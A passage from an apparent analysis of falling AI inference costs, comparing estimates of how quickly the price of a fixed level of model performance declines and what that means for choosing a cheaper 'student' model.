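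These figures imply that a model one year behind the best has a very large cost advantage. If last year's best performance now costs a fifth to a tenth of what it did, and the new best costs 3 to 18 times what last year's best did then, the new best costs 15 to 180 times as much as a model that matches last year's. At λ = 0.5, the weaker model would need a q of only 0.07 to 0.26. The range is very rough because the figures come from different benchmarks and the trend for software engineering rests on only 13 data points. The decline in cost was also uneven. On science questions, cost fell by a factor of 31 a year at the highest scores in the data and 1.7 at the lowest, so a student that is already weak won't get cheap nearly as quickly as one close to the frontier.

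Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reaches a more cautious conclusion. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a model of constant quality fell about 40 percent a year, but it did not fall in 2026. Zhu's estimates of the change in price per completed task range from a fall to a steep rise, and every confidence interval includes zero. Zhu has withdrawn an earlier version's finding that the price per task fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months, when the same models may have used a different number of tokens.

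This is compatible with the much faster declines that others report. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest way to reach each level, while Zhu's index covers all the models on sale. Zhu also has task data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options. The faster figure is more relevant to a developer choosing a student, who cares about the cheapest option. But it describes the market, and the developer's own student may use more tokens than the best models on the market. A laboratory that runs its own models can avoid this problem by counting the FLOP each model uses per finished task, including failed attempts and checks.
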